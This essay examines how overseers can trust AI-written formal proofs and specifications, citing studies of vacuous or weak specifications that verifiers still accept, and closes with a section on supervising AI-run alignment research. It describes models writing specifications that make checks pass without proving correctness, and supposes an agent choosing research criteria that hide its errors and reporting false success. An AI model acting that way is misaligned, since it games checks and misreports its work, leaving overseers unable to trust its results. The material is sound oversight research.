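The overseer may not be able to follow a proof but still has to know what it proves. For software, a proof shows that the program meets a formal specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. An agent could correctly prove that decrypting any record returns the original, even if the program only shifts each letter by one place, which is easy to break. The proof's value as an acceptance test therefore depends on who wrote the specification.

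Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project that drew the statements to be proved from existing tests. For 123 open-source libraries, developers had already written fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned the expected outcomes into statements about the compiled programs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 MB, and the core of the proof checker Rocq verified the proofs. The work took a few weeks.

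OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. Nobody could review that much text, but an overseer only needs to read the much shorter statements being proved. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. A fuzz test tries only some inputs, whereas a proof has to cover all of them.

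The guarantee covers only what the statements describe. They model each program as running alone, in a single thread, on a certain type of processor. They also require only that the program doesn't crash, so a program that strips the zeros from postcodes could still meet this requirement.

Stronger statements are harder to get right. In the same project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows the behaviour of CPython, the standard version. The proof relied on a formal description of CPython's behaviour, which could be wrong, so ordinary testing was still useful as a check. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both interpreters. The results matched 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known edge cases.

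### When a model writes the statement

The results are much worse when a model writes its own specifications and the only requirement is that a verifier accepts them. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 accepted specifications that six language models and two older automatic tools wrote for small Java programs. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, the part that states what must be true of the result, and 5.6% came with code that the model had changed, so the verifier had checked a different program.

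Other specifications had postconditions that were too weak. For example, one program swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model's specification for it required only that a lower-case letter produce some capital letter, so a program that turned "a" into "Q" would have satisfied it. The specification also excluded valid inputs such as "+".

Misu and colleagues measured such faults by testing each specification on correct results, to find false rejections, and on altered results, to find false acceptances.

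| What the specification did | Share of accepted specifications |
|---|---|
| Allowed at least 75% of correct results | 65.2% |
| Ruled out at least 75% of wrong results | 40.1% |
| Both | 35.6% |

The measure matched the verdict of two human raters on whether a specification was adequate in only 67 of 100 cases, and several of the models are old. But Houdini, an older tool that uses templates and no language model, shows how badly verifier acceptance can mislead. It had the highest acceptance rate, succeeding on 94.2% of the programs in one benchmark and 66.9% in the other. In 90.7% of its accepted specifications with a postcondition, the conditions on the input contradicted each other or excluded every valid input, so the postcondition applied to no valid input and was easy to satisfy.

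In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method for writing verified code with Claude Opus 4.7. On one set of simple problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to the separate specification. The other 3.4% had a postcondition that did not refer to it but may still be useful. The model was following its instructions when it omitted postconditions, since the example in the published prompt had none. The error was reporting 99.1% as though it measured correctness.

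Vempaty and colleagues propose rejecting any program whose postconditions don't refer to the specification, a check that takes under a hundredth of a second. This removes empty proofs but not weak specifications. For instance, the specification for finding the largest number in a list might require only that the result is not negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would then pass both the verifier and the check. Their own system enforced the check on every program, and 11.5% of verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests.

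An overseer can find weak specifications by trying to prove a false statement. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) adds test statements that should be unprovable, such as a wrong result for a given input. If the verifier proves one, the model has to try again. Some of Claude Opus 4.5's specifications had been too weak even though the verifier accepted the programs.

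Misu and colleagues gave coding agents their measure as a tool to use while writing, then scored the results on tests the agents had not seen.

| Agent and benchmark | Adequate without the tool | Adequate with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, easier set | 60% | 75% |
| Codex, harder set | 25% | 41% |
| Claude Code, easier set | 52% | 62% |
| Claude Code, harder set | 23% | 28% |

The first three gains were statistically significant. Claude Code's gains came with a drop in the share of its specifications that the verifier accepted, from 86% to 74% on the easier set and from 68% to 45% on the harder one. Even with the tool, both agents wrote inadequate specifications for more than half of the harder problems.

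The tool's standard for correct results also came from running the existing program, so a bug in that program would become part of the standard. For new software, the overseer has to supply the examples. The manager can easily give a postcode and the form it should have in the database, but secrecy has no such example, so the manager would need an expert to write or approve the statement about it.

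### AI research by AI

AI developers now face the same problem in AI safety research. Some questions have an agreed measure, and agents have done well on them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on reducing ten alignment failures that already had public benchmarks, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, and had to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once without greatly reducing the model's general ability.

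The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had used. Methods that 28 experienced researchers developed for the same benchmarks, with up to eight hours to work, did less well. The comparison probably favours the agents, because the researchers had to produce their methods in a single attempt. But giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not improve the results.

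In this study, people had set the measures, and the agents chose only how to improve the results. A researcher also has to decide what is worth measuring and which projects are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose between projects by giving them 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments and asking which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

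Fable 5 got about 55 of the 92 pairs right, while guessing would get about 46, give or take five. It may therefore have some ability to judge proposals, but the evidence is weak.

*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, not whether the projects they preferred succeeded, so a model could disagree with the researchers and be right. But an overseer who can't wait years for the outcome has no better standard, and couldn't tell a model with unusual insight from one with poor judgment.

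Agents' poor judgment could do harm even if they don't intend to deceive anyone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that safety research includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Agents could produce convincing work on these tasks with errors that neither they nor people notice, and developers would then wrongly believe that their next model was safe. An agent that chose its own research criteria could add to this danger by choosing ones that don't reveal its errors. For example, it might test a model for deception only by asking it direct questions, and report success even though the model lies unprompted.

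For now, agents have earned more freedom over research methods than over research criteria. They can still draft criteria, since a person may recognise a good measure without having thought of it. But one researcher's approval is weak protection when experts agree on only about three pairs in four. Even that figure is for relatively clear cases, because the researchers who scored proposals for *TASTE* discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark kept only judgments they held with strong confidence. An overseer can arrange the same kind of discussion, but must still judge the proposals on which nobody is confident.
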